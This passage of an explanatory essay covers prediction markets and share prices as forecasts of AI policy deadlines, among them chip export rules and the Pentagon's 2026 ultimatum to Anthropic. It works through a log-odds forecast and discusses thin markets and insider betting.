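Nvidia's share price is the natural market measure for chip rules, but it mostly followed the news. The shares rose about 3 percent on 7 May 2025, when press reports said the administration would drop the diffusion rule, and almost 6 percent on 13 May, when the administration dropped it. The second rise is a poor measure of the rule's effect on Nvidia's value, because the company announced a large sale of chips to Saudi Arabia the same day.

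The US limits on Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for China to comply with earlier export controls, came without an announced deadline. The government told Nvidia on 9 April 2025 that it would need a licence to sell the chip there. Nvidia made this public after trading closed on 15 April. Its shares were then within about 2 percent of their 9 April price, and they fell about 7 percent the next day. In July the government said it would grant licences, and the shares rose about 4 percent. Investors had no warning either time. Governments have good reason not to name a date for export controls, because buyers would stockpile. BIS gave four days' notice of its November 2026 rule, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says some of the changes were not generally anticipated.

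Share prices were no help in forecasting the chip tariffs either. Trump said in mid-April 2025 that he would announce the rate within a week, and in January 2026 he imposed a 25 percent tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips. In April 2025, other tariff news was moving chip shares so much that nobody could have used them to calculate the probability that he would keep his promise.

Of the thirteen deadlines, only the Pentagon's has an event contract with a usable record. Anthropic let the US military use its Claude models, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on 27 February. Otherwise he would declare the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government had never given an American firm, or use the Defense Production Act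 to force it to comply. Axios first reported the ultimatum in *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026), and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the dates.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. That night a Polymarket contract on whether Hegseth would ban Claude by 31 March rose to 49 cents, then fell to 25, according to *Hegseth's Anthropic Ultimatum Expires Today* (Benzinga, 2026), which interpreted the fall as a sign that bettors expected a compromise or a retreat. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, 73 minutes before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation a little over an hour later.

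### A worked forecast of the Pentagon's deadline

Suppose that somebody on 27 February, before Trump's post, wanted the probability that this contract would pay out.

Forecasting a deadline starts with the exact wording of the question. Struct's *Will Pete Hegseth ban Claude by March 31?* reproduces the rules of a Polymarket contract that paid if the Pentagon ended its business with Anthropic or broadly banned Claude. An official announcement counted. A question on the forecasting site Manifold asked whether the government would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. Manifold's *What will happen between Anthropic and the Pentagon?* (2026) records the creator's decision that a social media post did not count, so that question had to wait for the formal letters, dated 3 March. The Polymarket contract was also easier to satisfy than the threat itself, since cancelling Anthropic's contract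 would have been enough. It ran for a month after the deadline, so a short extension would not have settled it.

For a comparison set, a forecaster in February could reasonably start with Bloomberg's count of Trump's tariff threats, which was already available and covered economic penalties threatened by the same administration. About 12 of the 49 threats had come true, or 0.24. Wake Up To Politics' tally of Trump's dated announcements also looks useful, but it wasn't published until April.

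The formula from the first section corrects the price for the risk premium by dividing the market's odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) by m, the value of a dollar to investors if the event happens relative to its value if it doesn't. A ban on Claude makes few investors poorer, so m should be close to 1. Even with a generous m of 1.1, the price of 0.25 corresponds to a probability of 0.23.

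A forecaster can combine the two numbers by averaging the natural logarithms of their odds and converting the result back to a probability. On this log-odds scale, an even chance is zero and the step from 0.01 to 0.02 is a large change, whereas a plain average of probabilities treats that step as small. The base rate has odds of 12/37 and log-odds of −1.13, and the corrected price has log-odds of −1.19. Their average is −1.16, which is a probability of 0.24.

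Giving the two equal weight is a judgement. It hardly matters here because they nearly agree, but that depends on when the price is taken. At the previous night's price of 49 cents, the same calculation gives 0.35.

The choice of comparison cases matters much more. Anthropic had already refused by 27 February, so threats that ended when the target gave way are no longer comparable. Sweijs's figures imply that issuers went on to use coercive measures or force after at least four in five first refusals.

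| Comparison set | Base rate | Log-odds | Combined with the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated threats of non-military penalties, from the earlier tally | 1 in 6 | −1.61 | 0.20 |
| Trump's tariff threats | 12 in 49 | −1.13 | 0.24 |
| Ultimata that the target at first refused | 4 in 5 | 1.39 | 0.52 |

The same price can therefore lead to forecasts from 0.20 to 0.52. A forecaster who can't choose between the tariff threats and the refused ultimatums could average both with the price and get 0.42.

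The contract paid out, which makes the refused ultimata look like the right comparison, but one outcome cannot show that they were. The arguments for and against using them were both available beforehand. The argument against is that Sweijs's cases are disputes between states, many of them about war, and that his figures are round numbers from an interview.

New evidence changes the forecast by adding to its log-odds. Suppose the Pentagon had asked its suppliers how much they relied on Claude, and that it was three times as likely to ask before a real ban as before a bluff. The odds of a ban would triple, raising its probability from 0.24 to 0.48. News that a reliable replacement was ready for classified work would also have raised the estimate, because the threat would have been easier to carry out. Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, but Pentagon officials conceded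 that Grok, the model they had just signed up from Elon Musk's xAI, was less advanced.

Evidence of a bluff is harder to judge. If ongoing talks were three times as likely before a bluff as before a real threat, hearing of them would have cut the forecast from 0.24 to 0.09. That change would have been a mistake. According to the court's record, the two sides exchanged draft contract language until 4 March, five days after the announcement, and the Pentagon wrote "we are very close here" after imposing the ban. The two threatened punishments also looked like a bluff, because the Defense Production Act would have treated the company as essential to national security while the designation treated it as a danger, but Hegseth went ahead with the designation.

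### The dangers of relying on such prices

Many contracts on AI policy hardly trade. The ban contract had drawn about $345,000 before the announcement, just over a tenth of its final $3 million. Orrery's *Anthropic's "supply chain risk" designation removed by May 31?* listed a 24 percent chance for a contract that had traded $43. Struct's *Anthropic's supply chain risk designation removed by...?* counted 83 traders across all the dates for that question.

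Contracts on a deal between Anthropic and the Pentagon were busier, with 777 traders, but still hard to interpret. On 18 May, Orrery (2026) listed a deal by 31 May at 14 cents and one by 30 June at 23 cents. These prices imply an average chance of about 1.1 percent a day for the rest of May and 0.3 percent a day in June. Traders may have had a reason to expect an early deal, or a few stale orders may have produced the difference. There was too little trading to tell which from the prices.

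Thin contracts are also cheap to manipulate. If sellers offer only 2,000 shares between 24 and 40 cents, someone can buy them all for about $640 and raise the quoted chance of an event from 24 to 40 percent. A company that wanted to look threatened, or an official who wanted a threat to look serious, could easily afford that. In a busy market the distortion should not last, because other traders can profit by selling the overpriced contract, but in a market with 83 traders there may be nobody watching.

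Proof of such manipulation is scarce. Benzinga's *Polymarket faces fresh insider trading scrutiny* (2026) reports a *Haaretz* investigation of an account that made $200,000 on the ceasefire with Iran and bet about $40,000 on Benjamin Netanyahu remaining Israel's prime minister. *Haaretz* suggested that the bettor may have been trying to move the odds. But the motive can't be inferred from the size of the bet, and the bettor might simply have felt confident after winning $200,000.

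A more serious worry is that market prices can influence the events they forecast. A company that sees a 25 percent chance of punishment has less reason to concede, and its customers have less reason to prepare. Officials who see a calm market may conclude that the punishment is harmless. After the designation, a contract tracking Anthropic's expected value at its stock-market listing fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion and recovered within a day or two, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. It recovered partly because traders gave the designation a 28 percent chance of surviving in court.

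In its *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* of 26 March 2026, the court found that the government's measures would "cripple" Anthropic, even though the price had recovered. Both assessments could be right, because the court considered the measures as announced, while the price also reflected the chance that they would not last. A judge who took the recovery as proof of no harm and denied the injunction would have removed one of the reasons for the recovery. In August the same court ruled the measures unlawful, although a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation in September.

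A rising share price or a low contract price is also easy to mistake for a sign of safety. Nvidia's shares rose when investors learned that the diffusion rule would be dropped, because the company could sell more chips. The effect of the chips' wider spread on the world's safety mattered to the share price only where it might affect profits. Similarly, a low price on a contract about a safety rule can mean that the rule is unlikely to arrive, which should alarm a safety researcher.

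The people with the best information may also leave the market. *Vindman Leads Bipartisan Effort*, from the Office of Congressman Eugene Vindman, announces a letter from members of both parties asking Hegseth to forbid service members from betting on national security. Such a ban is sensible even if it makes prices less accurate, because a bet by someone who has seen the plans can warn the target. A safety team also should not want its forecasts to depend on leaks.

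### Why use them anyway

The alternative to a market price is usually a commentator's impression, which has no probability or date attached and leaves no record that anyone can score. A price of 25 cents on a stated event by 31 March was a poor forecast, and everybody could see that. Few people who said that week that Hegseth was bluffing had made as clear a prediction.

Prices can also correct the impression that news coverage gives. Market prices implied that the designation would do Anthropic little damage, although it sounded like a disaster, and Astral Codex Ten's writer called this a "bold and counterintuitive stance". The writer's explanation was that the law limited the designation to work on defence contracts and that Amazon, Google and Microsoft had too much invested in Anthropic to abandon it. By November Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public, which fits the market forecast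 better than the first headlines.

The strongest argument is that a user often doesn't need an accurate probability. Suppose a defence contractor could line up a replacement for Claude for $1 million, and that being caught without one would cost $10 million (both figures are invented). Preparing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a ban is above 10 percent. The forecasts from the three comparison sets range from 20 to 52 percent, and the market price alone is also above 10 percent, so they all lead to the same decision. A contractor who treats a 25 percent chance as "no ban" and does nothing would be making a mistake.

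A safety team or a government office can work the same way. Before a deadline, it can write down how likely the event would have to be for it to act, because a threshold set in advance is harder to argue away once the price becomes inconvenient. It should check how much money has traded and exactly what the contract pays for, and compare the price with more than one set of past cases. A jump in the price is then a good reason to call someone who knows the situation, but a fall is a much weaker reason to stop asking, since the ban contract lost half its value in the last day before it paid out.
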